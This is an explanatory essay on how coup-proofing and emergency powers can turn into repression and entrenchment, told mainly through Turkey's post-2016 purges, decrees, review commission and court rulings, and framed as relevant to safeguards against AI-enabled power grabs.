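# How measures against coups become tools of repression and entrenchment, and what that means for safeguards against AI power grabs

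## How coup prevention works and how it can be misused

Coup prevention covers everything a government does to stop soldiers or officials from removing its leader illegally. Governments choose commanders for their loyalty, set up guard units outside the army, spy on officers, and arrest or dismiss suspected plotters. In the Ottoman Empire, for example, the Janissaries, the infantry at the core of the army, deposed or killed five sultans, and the sultans responded with bribes, purges and executions, according to the scholars Ülgül and Demir. Such measures can protect a lawful government, but they can also leave a leader with more power than the danger called for, and stay in force long after the danger has passed. Proposals to stop people from using advanced AI to seize power face the same problem, because somebody has to hold whatever powers the safeguards require.

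### The basic terms

A coup is an illegal, overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to remove the sitting leader. This definition follows Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), which counts an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed by this standard, because the Soviet officials who deposed him held power for only three days. A coup can be bloodless, but it must be illegal, so a general who only advises a prime minister to resign has not staged one.

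In a self-coup, a leader already in office seizes further power illegally. Khaled el-Azm became premier of Syria in 1962 through a vote of confidence, then dissolved parliament, ruled by decree and sought powers outside the constitution. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) counts 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. A leader who says he is stopping a coup may be carrying out a self-coup.

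Coup-proofing means lasting changes to armies, security services and appointments that make a coup harder to organise or win. Sultan Abdulhamit, for instance, kept the Ottoman navy shut up in Istanbul's Golden Horn for almost thirty years so that it could not rise against him. One form is counterbalancing, in which a ruler sets up rival armed forces outside the regular army so that no one force can seize power alone. Powell (2017) describes the rivals as "mutually suspicious". Saudi Arabia, for example, recruits its National Guard from tribes loyal to the royal family. According to Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999), the government planned in the 1970s to build garrisons for the guard between the capital and the regular army, which it was sending to the country's edges.

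A purge is the removal of a group of officials or officers for suspected disloyalty. Syria's Baath Party purged Sunni officers after its 1963 coup. Personalization is the shift of control over appointments, security forces and decisions from a ruling group to one leader. Hafez al-Asad pushed aside his fellow general Salah al-Jadid in 1970, took sole power in Syria, and let only a few security chiefs telephone him. An emergency decree is a rule with the force of law that the executive issues during a declared state of emergency. The Turkish government used such decrees to dismiss officials after the failed coup in July 2016.

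### How each technique hinders plotters

A coup has to be quick because the rest of the government and the population must accept the small group that seizes the centre of the state before loyal forces can react. Plotters therefore need troops near the capital, partners they can trust, and secrecy. Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, studied how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria denied plotters these advantages. He found five elements in each country: family, ethnic and religious loyalties in the posts that matter for a coup; an armed force parallel to the army; several security agencies with overlapping remits; technical skill in the regular officer corps; and the money to pay for these measures.

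The parallel force has to be strong, loyal and close enough to fight disloyal troops around the seats of government, but it need not be able to beat the army in a civil war. It should take its orders through a channel that bypasses the defence ministry. Army plotters must then win the force over or plan to defeat it. Either way they need more units and more people, any of whom may reveal the plot. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) likewise describe counterbalancing as a way to make coordination harder for plotters.

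Syria's system of balancing military forces against each other was nearly put to the test in 1984, when President Asad fell ill and suspected his brother Rifaat of wanting to succeed him. Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, four brigades that made up the largest force in Damascus. Asad brought in the Special Forces and part of an armoured division, and the two sides faced each other for weeks until Rifaat backed down. He later went into exile. The balance of forces had worked, but the threat came from a force that Asad himself had created to protect against coups.

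Appointing loyal officers reduces the motive for a coup as well as the opportunity, since an officer whose family or sect does well under the ruler has less to gain from replacing him. But the group a ruler trusts may be too small to fill the armed forces. Asad's religious minority, the Alawites, made up about 12 percent of Syrians. Quinlivan calculates that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered 13.7 per 1,000 inhabitants. By comparison, the United States has slightly more than 2 uniformed police officers per 1,000, and a state may need as many as 20 security personnel per 1,000 in an internal conflict like Northern Ireland's. A minority of that size can staff a secret police and some guard divisions, but probably not a large field army, so rulers keep their most trusted people for the posts from which someone could launch or stop a coup.

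Rulers rotate commanders so often that none builds a stable following. A new commander does not know which subordinates would obey an illegal order and which would report it. Ülgül and Demir include this measure, though it is missing from Quinlivan's list.

Overlapping intelligence services can protect a leader from a coup by the head of a single service. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, then Iraq's only security chief, nearly succeeded in a coup despite poor organisation and little political support. Iraqi leaders afterwards created more security agencies. When several services watch the army and one another, and each reports directly to the leader, a plotter cannot make himself safe by recruiting one of them.

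Rulers can also limit what troops are able to do. The Saudi air force often restricts fuel for training flights, which limits the range of its aircraft. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) also mentions dispersing units across the country and requiring them to communicate through central channels. These limits make it harder for officers to agree on a time and place for a coup, but they also make it harder to fight a foreign army. Quinlivan's three regimes still invested in officers' technical education, and he argues that skill itself deters coups, because a trained officer who sees a guard division near the palace concludes that he needs several times its strength. He then makes detailed plans, brings in more units and sends more messages, which gives the security services more to find.

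Coup-proofing can weaken an army in war, and the protection it gives rulers may be incomplete. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Syria gave its new Soviet T-62 tanks to guard and reserve formations, while Egypt gave its own to the brigades that led the attack across the Suez Canal. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that coup-proofing helps rulers stay in power longer but does not necessarily make officers less inclined to attempt a coup.

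### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler needs an army to fight foreign enemies and rebels, but an army strong enough to protect him is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. The ruler can keep the army weak and risk defeat, or strengthen it and risk a coup. The usual view is that a greater outside threat raises the risk of a coup because it forces the ruler to strengthen the army.

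McMahon and Slantchev think this reasoning overlooks that a general who seizes power must still face the ruler's enemy. The soldiers who overthrew Mali's president in March 2012, for example, still had to fight a Tuareg rebellion. They build a model on this point in which a general commands a force of strength *s*, which is its resources multiplied by his competence, and beats an opponent of strength *x* with probability *s*/(*s* + *x*). The ruler's own guard has strength 1 and the outside enemy has strength *T*. Supreme power is worth 1 to the general, his present position is worth *b*, and staging a coup reduces his payoff by *c*.

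If he stays loyal, he has to beat only the enemy, and can expect *b* × *s*/(*s* + *T*). If he rebels, he has to beat the guard and then the enemy, and can expect *s*/(*s* + 1) × *s*/(*s* + *T*) − *c*. Comparing the two shows that he stays loyal when

*T* ≥ (*s*/*c*) × [*s*/(*s* + 1) − (*b* + *c*)].

McMahon and Slantchev's graphs use *b* = 0.25, *c* = 0.30 and enemies of strength 1 and 4. Suppose the general's force has strength 4. He rebels when the enemy is weak, because a coup is worth 0.34 to him and loyalty only 0.20. He stays loyal when the enemy is strong, because loyalty is then worth 0.125 and a coup 0.10.

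A ruler who knows the size of an external threat can always limit the army's resources enough to prevent a coup, though the army may then be too weak to defeat the enemy. The ruler can't rely on this when the general knows more about the enemy. If the ruler prepares for a small threat, the army stays loyal but a large enemy may overwhelm it. If the ruler prepares for a large threat that turns out to be small, the general has both the means to rebel and a reason to. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about the threat, not the need to meet it, raises the risk of disloyalty.

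The model is deliberately simple and takes the ruler's other coup-proofing measures as given. Its main result depends on the plotters having to face the ruler's enemy once they take power. A general who planned to make peace with that enemy would have less to fear. The model also implies that if outside threats keep officers loyal, a ruler has a reason to preserve some of those threats.

Leaders can also ease the dilemma by sharing power rather than concentrating it. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine attribute the durability of regimes founded in rebellion to power-sharing between the leader and the commanders who fought beside him. Their shared history makes their promises to each other credible.

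### Side effect and pretext

A ruler may sincerely fear a coup and gain power as a side effect of guarding against it. After 1973, Iraq's leaders had good reason to distrust a single security chief, and the agencies they added also gave them informers throughout the population. In other cases the threat is a pretext, and the ruler's main reason for the measure is something else. When Hitler had Ernst Röhm and other rivals killed in 1934, Nazi propaganda presented the killings as defence against a putsch.

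A government can use a real threat as a pretext for acting against its opponents. After an attempt to assassinate Turkey's president, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, in 1926, prosecutors accused several prominent military men in the opposition of planning a coup. The court acquitted Kazım Karabekir, Ali Fuat Cebesoy and Refet Bele, but Ülgül and Demir note that the trials still broke the connection between the military and the political opposition. The acquittals do not show whether the government acted more out of fear or to exploit an opportunity.

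Outsiders can seldom tell whether repression is a side effect of stopping a real plot or whether the plot is a pretext. The government that gains from announcing a plot also controls the evidence for it, since its security services hold the intercepted messages, informers' reports and confessions. A government that has invented a plot will not release these files, but an honest one may also withhold them to protect its informers. The sooner the police stop a conspiracy, the less evidence there is that anyone would have gone through with it. In October 2000 the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged coup plot, and Powell and Thyne judge it unclear whether the officers would ever have attempted anything.

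Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours from their dataset of coups, partly because governments often have an incentive to invent or exaggerate them to justify repression. When they checked earlier lists, they removed 167 entries in which nobody had openly challenged the leader, most of them plots and rumours. This makes the data more reliable, but studies that rely on it miss many of the cases in which an alleged coup threat is most likely to be a pretext.

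### From seizure to entrenchment

Seizing power, consolidating it and entrenching it are separate steps. Someone seizes power by taking control of an office or of powers that the law does not give him. He consolidates it by removing rivals and bringing the army, the courts and the ministries under his control. He entrenches it through changes that make those in power hard to remove by lawful means after the original threat has passed. The officers who took power in Turkey in May 1960 took all three steps. Fearing a countercoup, they dismissed almost all the generals and thousands of other officers, and in 1961 they set up a National Security Council through which the military kept a hold on elected governments. An incumbent who has seized nothing can also consolidate and entrench his power. A power to dismiss officers without a hearing will stop a colonel who is plotting a coup, but it also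 lets the incumbent replace neutral officers with followers. If that power never lapses, he can use it to keep out anyone who might enforce an election result against him. Leaders already in office have often enlarged their power by one means or another. *Incumbent takeovers* lists 495 such episodes under 279 leaders between 1918 and 2019.

Outsiders usually can't determine a ruler's motives, but they can often establish what he did with the powers. Four questions apply to every case.

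1. Could others check the evidence of the threat? An independent court or a parliamentary inquiry can test a claim that would otherwise rest on the government's word.
2. Who held the new powers, and who could overrule them? A commander who answers to a legislature is in a different position from one who answers only to the leader he protects.
3. How far beyond the plotters did the powers reach? Arrests of the officers who moved troops fit the stated purpose; dismissals of teachers or judges need a separate justification.
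4. Did the powers end? Some lapse on a fixed date, while others pass into ordinary law and remain available against people who had no part in the plot.

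## Turkey's state of emergency and the powers that outlasted it

On the night of 15 July 2016, a group of Turkish officers calling themselves the Peace at Home Council tried to overthrow parliament, the government and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The plotters controlled more than 8,000 soldiers, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). They bombed the parliament building, attacked the hotel where Erdoğan was staying, took the chief of the general staff hostage, blocked the Bosphorus bridges with tanks and fired on people who came out to oppose them. The government counted more than 250 dead, including civilians, and more than 2,000 injured. Loyal troops and crowds resisted, and the coup failed within hours. All four parties in parliament, including the pro-Kurdish opposition, condemned it.

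The next day the government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish cleric who lived in Pennsylvania until his death in October 2024. Gülen's movement ran schools, charities and businesses, and the government says his followers had also been secretly taking posts in the army, the police and the courts. Officials cite circumstantial evidence and statements by captured plotters. Gülen denied any part in the coup and called for an international inquiry. The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which Turkey belongs, has a panel of constitutional lawyers called the Venice Commission. Its *Opinion on Emergency Decree Laws Nos. 667-676* (2016) leaves the question to the courts but assumes, for its analysis, that Gülen's supporters made up at least part of the group behind the coup.

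A parliamentary commission also investigated, but its final report never appeared, and neither the army chief nor the intelligence chief testified before it, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey's post-coup crackdown, 10 years on* (2026). Exiled journalists linked to the Gülen movement founded the centre, so it has a stake in the dispute. Anyone could see that soldiers had attempted a coup, but it was harder to check who had planned it. Outsiders had almost no way to check the claim behind the purges that more than 100,000 public employees had ties to the planners or to other terrorist groups.

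### How an emergency decree removed an official

On 20 July the cabinet declared a state of emergency, which parliament approved the next day. The government extended it seven times before it ended on 18 July 2018. During the emergency, the constitution allowed the cabinet, chaired by the president, to issue decrees without asking parliament first. The cabinet had to submit each decree to parliament on the day of publication, and parliament's rules gave deputies 30 days to decide on it. But parliament was in recess until 1 October, and the government argued that the 30 days began only when deputies returned. They did not approve the first decree, no. 667, until 18 October, almost three months after it took effect. Deputies had interrupted their recess to approve the state of emergency, so the speaker or the president could have recalled them again.

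A 1983 law listed the measures a government could take in an emergency, and dismissing public employees was not among them. The government argued that the list was not exhaustive and that its decrees had the same legal rank as the 1983 law. The Venice Commission objected that this reading would make the constitution's requirement for a law setting the limits in advance pointless.

To decide whether a state school teacher, for example, had a link to Gülen, officials looked for signs such as an account at Bank Asya, membership of certain trade unions, use of the encrypted messaging app ByLock, a subscription to a Gülenist periodical, children at a Gülenist school, or a report from a colleague or neighbour. The government did not publish these criteria or say how many were enough. The decrees required only "membership, affiliation or connection", so almost any contact could count.

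The cabinet then put the teacher's name on a list attached to a decree. She lost her job when the decree appeared in the Official Gazette. Nobody had shown her the evidence or asked for her side, and the list gave no reasons. The decree also barred her for life from public employment and private security work, cancelled her passport and gave her fifteen days to leave her home if she lived in public housing. A later decree let the authorities cancel her husband's passport too. Because her name was now public, it was harder for her to find work with a private employer.

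Decree 667 also let ministries and other public bodies dismiss their own staff, and let the highest courts and the judicial council dismiss judges. These dismissals were hardly more individual. On 31 August 2016 the council dismissed several thousand judges and prosecutors in a 60-page decision that described the Gülen network at length but cited no evidence against anyone on its list. The Constitutional Court had dismissed two of its own members on 4 August. It held that a majority of its judges needed only to be convinced of a link to the network, and it cited no evidence. The remaining judges, who would hear challenges to the decrees, had just seen how easily a judge could be dismissed.

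Dismissed officials had no obvious place to appeal. The lists of dismissals were part of the decrees, which had the rank of legislation, and ordinary courts do not review legislation. Verfassungsblog (2019) reported that some 70,000 people applied to the Constitutional Court, which told them to try other remedies first. Around 30,000 public servants went to the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected most of their applications for the same reason. The Council of Europe's secretary general then proposed a special body to examine the cases one by one, and the Turkish government created one by another emergency decree.

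### The review commission

The Inquiry Commission on State of Emergency Measures took its first applications in July 2017 and began deciding them in December, seventeen months after the coup attempt. By the end of 2018 it had decided about 50,500 and accepted 3,750, or 7.4 percent, according to figures that Düşünce Suçu?!na Karşı Girişim (2019), a Turkish free-speech initiative, republished from the press. The pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah reported that the commission had accepted 17,960 applications and rejected 109,332 by the time it closed in January 2023, which is an acceptance rate of 14.1 percent. The share of dismissed people who won reinstatement was probably close to this but not identical, because associations, newspapers and television stations that had been shut down could also apply.

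Bianet (2018) reported that people whom the commission rejected had 60 days to sue in one of four administrative courts in Ankara. Some therefore waited more than five years before any judge looked at their dismissal.

The commission's defenders stress that it gave reasons for every decision, applied 116 criteria and accepted applications from 1,956 people whose only apparent link was through a husband or wife. More than half of the rejected cases involved people whom criminal courts had sentenced to prison. The Turkish government also points out that the Strasbourg court recognised the commission as a remedy that applicants had to use. But the court ruled on 12 June 2017, before the commission had taken any applications, so the ruling shows only that the court thought the procedure worth trying.

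The Arrested Lawyers Initiative's *Comprehensive Report on Turkey's Inquiry Commission on State of Emergency Measures* (2019) summarises a study of 193 applications by the Turkey Human Rights Litigation Support Project. The study found that the commission lacked safeguards for its independence and that applicants had to prove they had no links to banned groups without knowing the evidence against them. The commission's members had fixed terms, but rules published by the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs allowed them to be removed if an investigation or prosecution was opened against them. A member who angered the government therefore ran some risk of losing his seat without being convicted.

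### How many people the measures reached

Published totals for dismissals range from about 121,000 to about 130,000 and do not all count the same people. The commission's figure of 125,678 covers people dismissed from public service by decree, except those already reinstated by later decrees. Daily Sabah (2020) also gives a total of nearly 132,000 "measures", which adds cancelled scholarships, the lost ranks of retired personnel and closed institutions. Amnesty International's *Turkey* (2018) gives a figure of almost 130,000 public-sector workers, including doctors, police officers and academics. The Stockholm Center for Freedom counts over 121,000 civil servants and separately lists more than 26,000 expelled members of the armed forces, without making clear whether the two groups overlap. None of these dismissal totals includes the private-school staff who lost their jobs when the decrees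 closed their schools. The authorities revoked the licences of 22,474 such teachers.

The judicial council suspended 2,745 judges and prosecutors the day after the coup attempt. By mid-November 2016 the authorities had dismissed 3,673 judges, 198 of whom they later reinstated. Over the whole emergency they dismissed 4,156 judges and prosecutors.

Decree 667 allowed the police to hold suspects for up to 30 days before bringing them to a judge. By the government's count, the police had detained 45,225 people in investigations of the Gülen network by late October 2016. Most saw a judge within five days, but 6,669 waited more than ten and 292 waited between 26 and 30. *The failed coup and Turkey's path towards autocracy* (Aydın, 2026), an analysis for a German research institute, puts arrests by the end of 2016 at around 125,000, including 36,000 to 40,000 people in pre-trial detention. In July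 2026 Turkey's justice minister reported 127,102 convictions over alleged Gülen links since 2016 and legal proceedings against 720,338 people, which is about ninety for every soldier the plotters controlled on the night of the coup.

The first decree alone dissolved 934 schools, 1,125 associations, 109 student dormitories, 15 universities and 29 trade unions, and transferred their property to the state without compensation. Aydın counts 131 closed media companies, including 45 newspapers and 16 television stations. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Amendments to the Constitution* (2017) gives a figure of 190, which came from the Turkish authorities and includes magazines and publishing houses.

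### Kurdish politicians, academics and journalists

Many of the dismissals targeted alleged sympathisers of the PKK, the Kurdish armed group that has fought the Turkish state since the 1980s, and had nothing to do with Gülen. The government argued that terrorist organisations were exploiting the disorder after the coup attempt, and Turkey had suffered several terrorist attacks. But in its explanatory notes to the first decrees, the cabinet had given their purpose as defeating the Gülen network. The Venice Commission therefore questioned whether the same decrees were still justified when the government used them against other groups.

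Decree 674 of September 2016 amended the law on municipalities to let the state choose replacements for mayors suspended for aiding terrorism. The government used the power mostly in Kurdish-majority towns where voters had elected opposition mayors. The Venice Commission found that the decrees included measures beyond what the Turkish constitution and international standards allowed, according to the Council of Europe's 2017 report *Turkey emergency decree laws are obstructing local democracy*. In November 2016 the police arrested Selahattin Demirtaş and Figen Yüksekdağ, the joint leaders of the pro-Kurdish HDP, then the third-largest party in parliament.

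The decrees also dismissed some of the more than 2,000 academics who had signed a petition in early 2016 urging the government to end its military operations in Kurdish-majority areas. Alan reported in *Turkey's state of emergency commission dismisses 4 peace academics' applications* that the review commission refused to reinstate four of them about five years later. The petition came half a year before the coup attempt and concerned a different conflict, so it is hard to see the dismissal of its signatories as a defence against another coup.

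By the end of 2016 the authorities were holding 149 journalists. They also targeted people in civil society who had no known tie to Gülen. Osman Kavala, a businessman and human rights defender, has been in prison since 2017. Prosecutors accused him over the coup attempt and the 2013 protests in Istanbul's Gezi Park. In August 2026 the Strasbourg court's Grand Chamber, its highest formation, ruled that his detention was unlawful and that the authorities had acted in bad faith. It also found that they had convicted him for an ulterior purpose, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Türkiye* (2026). Courts rarely make findings about a government's motives, so Kavala's case is stronger evidence of a pretext than the size of the purge, which might also have resulted from panic.

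### What the government needed and what it took

The Turkish government defended the decrees by arguing that a secret network inside the state could strike again after its first attempt had failed, and that ordinary procedures would be too slow to stop it. The government said it had tried disciplinary inquiries and transfers before 2016, but that Gülenists in the institutions concerned had obstructed them. It also held Gülenists responsible for fabricating evidence in earlier coup trials of army officers. Officials insisted that they had examined each employee's file before dismissing anyone, and that thousands had returned to work after objecting to their dismissal.

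The Venice Commission accepted much of this. It fully agreed that the coup attempt threatened the life of the nation, which is the legal test for suspending some human rights obligations. It also accepted that the government had to quickly remove people clearly implicated in the coup, and even that a loose test of loyalty might be acceptable for a time.

Its main objection was that the measures were permanent. A suspended official cannot use his post for a coup any more than a dismissed one can, and money in a frozen bank account cannot fund a coup. Suspensions and temporary administrators would have given the state most of the protection it needed and left time to sort the guilty from the innocent. The government might have answered that courts full of Gülenists would have reinstated the suspended officials. That argument has some merit for the judiciary in the summer of 2016, but much less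 for teachers and doctors, who could do little to help a coup and whose cases could have waited until the courts were working normally again.

Some measures, such as evicting an official's family from public housing, had no visible connection with security. The first decree also freed officials from legal liability for carrying it out. The government said this protected people who had to depart from normal rules, such as the deadline for bringing a detainee to a judge, but the commission feared that officials would take it as permission to mistreat prisoners.

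The commission was also doubtful about the first extension of the emergency, in October 2016. The government argued that Gülen's supporters were still inside the state and might attempt another coup. The commission called this "highly speculative" after more than 100,000 dismissals and tens of thousands of arrests, though it left the final judgment to the courts. The government extended the emergency six more times.

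### A new constitution and a new dismissal law

The emergency was still in force on 16 April 2017, when Turks voted on constitutional amendments that replaced the parliamentary system with an executive presidency. The amendments abolished the office of prime minister, gave the president broad powers over the executive and over appointments, and reduced parliament's ability to oversee him. During the campaign, the leaders of the HDP were in jail and many opposition media outlets were closed. The amendments passed narrowly, by about 1.4 million votes. During the count, the electoral board accepted ballots without the proper official stamp, around two million of them by Aydın's estimate. He believes that this decided the result. His estimate exceeds the margin, but whether the ballots changed the outcome depends on how many of them were Yes votes.

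A self-coup requires an illegal seizure of power. Parliament and then voters in a referendum approved the new presidency, so it does not clearly fit, even though the Venice Commission judged that the decrees of the preceding months had gone beyond what the constitution allowed. Entrenchment describes it better. The new system took effect in 2018 and gave the president powers with no end date.

After the state of emergency ended in July 2018, parliament passed Law 7145, which let public institutions keep dismissing employees through a shortened procedure, without the normal protections of civil service law. The law granted this power for three years, and parliament later extended it to four, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom. Including the two years of emergency decrees, the government could dismiss people by exceptional means for about six years after the one-night coup attempt.

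Emergency decrees had already written other changes into ordinary law, with no expiry date. They amended the rules on wiretapping and on replacing mayors, limited defendants in organised crime cases to three lawyers at a hearing, and let the police hold some suspects for 24 hours without a lawyer. The Venice Commission argued that such rules should not become permanent even if parliament later approved them, because deputies have little room for critical debate during an emergency.

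The replacement of mayors shows why the missing end date mattered. The first targets were mostly Kurdish politicians, but pressure on elected mayors has since spread to the CHP, the main opposition party. Aydın wrote in July 2026 that the government was still repressing the CHP and its mayors, and was trying to amend the constitution again to secure its hold on power.

### Yalçınkaya and the ByLock convictions

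Prosecutors could jail alleged Gülenists without emergency decrees by using Article 314 of the criminal code, which predates the coup attempt and punishes membership of an armed terrorist organisation. In 2017, a court sentenced Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher from Kayseri, to six years and three months under this article. The decisive evidence was his alleged use of ByLock. The courts also cited his account at Bank Asya and his membership of a trade union and a teachers' association that were both legal at the time.

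The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found in September 2023 that Turkey had violated his rights. According to the court's press release, *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023), the judges found by 11 votes to 6 that his conviction breached the ban on punishment without law. Turkish law required proof that a member had joined the organisation knowingly and shared its aims. The Turkish courts had instead treated the use of ByLock as proof of membership, whatever the messages said and whoever received them, which left an accused person almost no way to show his innocence.

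The judges also found, by 16 votes to 1, that the trial was unfair. The intelligence service had collected the ByLock data, and the Turkish courts did not let Yalçınkaya see the raw data about him or have an independent expert examine it. The courts also failed to answer his point that anyone could download the application from public sites until early 2016. The judges unanimously found a violation of his freedom of association as well.

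Turkey argued that the emergency justified its measures. The court acknowledged that the situation had been grave, but no state may suspend the ban on punishment without law, even in wartime. States may restrict the right to a fair trial in an emergency, but the Turkish government had not explained in detail why the coup attempt made it necessary to withhold the data. The judges did not rule that the emergency itself was unjustified.

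The ruling also weakens part of the case for the review commission. More than half of the applications the commission rejected came from people with prison sentences, and Turkish courts had reached at least some of those convictions by the method the Grand Chamber condemned. The number is unclear because other convictions rested on different evidence.

About 8,500 similar applications were waiting in Strasbourg in 2023, and the Turkish authorities had identified around 100,000 ByLock users. The court ordered Turkey to correct the problem for everyone affected. Turkey's justice minister, Yılmaz Tunç, replied that the court had shown it could not rule impartially, Daily Sabah reported. The judges then applied the ruling to the waiting cases in groups, covering 239 applications in July 2025, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Türkiye*, and 2,420 more in December.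 The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *ECtHR faults Turkey in 893 more cases over systemic flaws* reported a further 893 in 2026.

In May 2026 the Grand Chamber extended its reasoning beyond ByLock to the case of Şaban Yasak, whose conviction rested largely on witnesses who said he had held a post in the movement's network for students. A smaller panel of the court had unanimously found no violation in 2024. The Grand Chamber reversed that decision by 11 votes to 6, according to *Grand Chamber Finds Violation of Article 7 in Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026), a note by the European Criminal Bar Association, which had submitted comments in the case. The judges held that the Turkish courts had not shown that Yasak knew the movement had become a terrorist organisation, or that he had kept up his links to it with that knowledge. Six judges had also dissented in the ByLock case, so the court was divided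 both times on how much proof of knowledge a state must provide.

### What began before the coup attempt

Erdoğan's conflict with the Gülen movement was well under way by 2016. Both sides date the break to December 2013, when prosecutors opened corruption investigations that reached members of Erdoğan's government and, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom, his family. The government calls the investigations a first coup attempt by Gülenists, while the movement's side regards them as the reason for the persecution that followed. Over the next two and a half years, the authorities moved against Bank Asya and the newspaper *Zaman*, and investigated or transferred officials they suspected of sympathizing with Gülen.

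The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026) traces how the official description of the movement hardened over the same period. In 2008 Turkey's highest criminal court had issued a final ruling acquitting Gülen of leading a terrorist organisation. The National Security Council, which advises the government, called the movement a threat to public peace in February 2014 and a terrorist organisation for the first time in May 2016. A trial court also found that it was a terrorist organisation on 16 June 2016, a month before the coup attempt. The first final judgment with that finding came only in March 2017, so the government began dismissing people for links to a terrorist organisation before any final court ruling had established that the movement was one.

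The suspension of 2,745 judges and prosecutors within a day also points to earlier preparation. Nobody could have investigated that many people overnight, so the judicial council must have relied on names it already had. This fits the government's account of long-running inquiries into a hidden network. It also means most of the suspensions cannot have been based on evidence from the coup itself.

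Pressure on Kurdish politicians had also begun earlier. In May 2016 parliament lifted the immunity of deputies who faced criminal investigations, which made the later arrests of Demirtaş and Yüksekdağ possible.

Before the coup attempt of July 2016, the government had to pursue these conflicts through disciplinary boards and courts, and by its own account it achieved little. Afterwards it could dismiss tens of thousands of people in weeks without a hearing, and it had wide public support.

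The executive presidency is harder to attribute to the coup attempt. Erdoğan had campaigned for one before 2016, but his party had 317 of the 550 seats in parliament and needed 330 votes to call a referendum. The nationalist MHP had opposed the idea, but its leader offered his support in the autumn of 2016, and parliament passed the amendments in January 2017. The timing suggests that the coup attempt brought the two parties together, but the MHP's leader was also fighting off rivals in his own party that year, which gave him a separate reason to seek an alliance with Erdoğan.

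## Turkey's officer corps before and after 2016

Turkish prosecutors began putting officers on trial for alleged coup plots in 2008, eight years before the coup attempt of July 2016. The accusations were easy to believe, because the armed forces had forced out elected governments in 1960, 1971, 1980 and 1997. In 2007 the army also issued a public warning about secularism when the ruling party, the AKP, nominated Abdullah Gül for president. The AKP won that year's election with 46 percent of the vote.

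### The Ergenekon and Sledgehammer trials

In the Ergenekon case, prosecutors accused officers, journalists and others of belonging to a secret nationalist network that planned to bring down the government. Several serving and retired officers went to prison, including İlker Başbuğ, a former chief of the general staff. Ülgül and Demir report that public distrust of the military rose from 10–12 percent in 2007 to 27 percent in 2010. In 2011 the chief of the general staff, Işık Koşaner, and the commanders of the army, navy and air force retired in protest at the trials. The government replaced Koşaner with Necdet Özel, the gendarmerie commander, who rarely disagreed with it. An appeal court overturned the Ergenekon convictions in April 2016 because prosecutors had not proved that the network existed.

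The Sledgehammer case targeted the army more directly. Prosecutors alleged that General Çetin Doğan, who had commanded the First Army in Istanbul, and hundreds of other officers had planned a coup in 2003, soon after the AKP came to power. The main evidence was computer files that the journalist Mehmet Baransu had handed over.

Doğan's lawyer hired Arsenal Consulting, an American forensics firm, to examine three CDs of these files. Its *Preliminary Report* (2012) includes the example of a PowerPoint file whose title means "Annex B, deployment plan". According to the metadata, someone last saved the file on the evening of 19 February 2003 and burned the CD on 5 March 2003. But the file contained 84 references to schemas, which are published rules for how Office documents store their contents. Each reference was a web address that included the year 2006. Nobody registered the domain in those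 addresses until October 2005, and Office 2007 was the first version of the software to use them. So someone must have worked on the file years after 2003 and given it a false date.

Arsenal found the same fault in eight other presentations. Another 67 documents dated 2002 and 2003 referred to Calibri, a font that Microsoft first released to the public in 2006. All of these files were on two CDs, each written in a single session, so nobody could have added forged files to a genuine disc later. The two discs therefore date from mid-2006 at the earliest.

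The trial court still convicted the officers in 2012. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Evidence in Balyoz case not fabricated, court announces*, the judges reasoned that a document from 2003 looks different when opened in Office 2007. That might explain what appears on a screen, but it doesn't explain the references Arsenal found in the data stored on the discs, because opening a file does not rewrite a finished CD. The judges' explanation also could not account for a document, described in The National Interest's *A Turkish Tragedy*, that was dated December 2002 but contained a speech from November 2005.

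Arsenal was working for the defence, but Turkey's state science agency, TÜBİTAK, reached a similar conclusion about other files. It found that someone had altered the dates of key files on a hard drive from the Gölcük naval command (Hürriyet Daily News, *Key evidence in Turkey's Balyoz coup case 'fabricated,' expert report says*). In 2014 the Constitutional Court ruled unanimously that the courts had violated the defendants' rights in handling the digital data and the defendants' testimony. A retrial began that November, and on 31 March 2015 the court acquitted all 236 defendants at the prosecutor's request (Şahin, 2015, *Court acquits all 236 suspects in Sledgehammer coup trial*). It acquitted the remaining 62 officers a week later (JURIST, 2015, *Turkish court acquits 62 officers jailed for 2003 coup plot*). In its written reasons, the court called Baransu's digital evidence "definitely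 fabricated" (Daily Sabah, 2015, *Evidence Gülenist figure Baransu presented in coup plot case 'definitely fabricated'*).

By 2015 the government was blaming Gülenists for the forgeries, so the acquittals suited it. But Arsenal had published its findings in March 2012, more than a year and a half before the government broke with the movement. Anyone with the disc images and the right software could reproduce them. It is less certain who forged the files. Erdoğan's government had also gained from the prosecutions, because the protest resignations of 2011 let it choose a new high command. The invented coup plot therefore strengthened the government, whether or not anyone in the cabinet knew the evidence was false.

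### Did the trials help the officers of 2016?

Many Turkish officials believe that Gülenists staged the trials to remove their rivals, moved their own people into the vacant posts and used those posts to launch the 2016 coup attempt. Daily Sabah's *Turkish Army taps into technology, intelligence to weed out FETÖ* (2018) presents this as fact but does not name any officer who rose this way.

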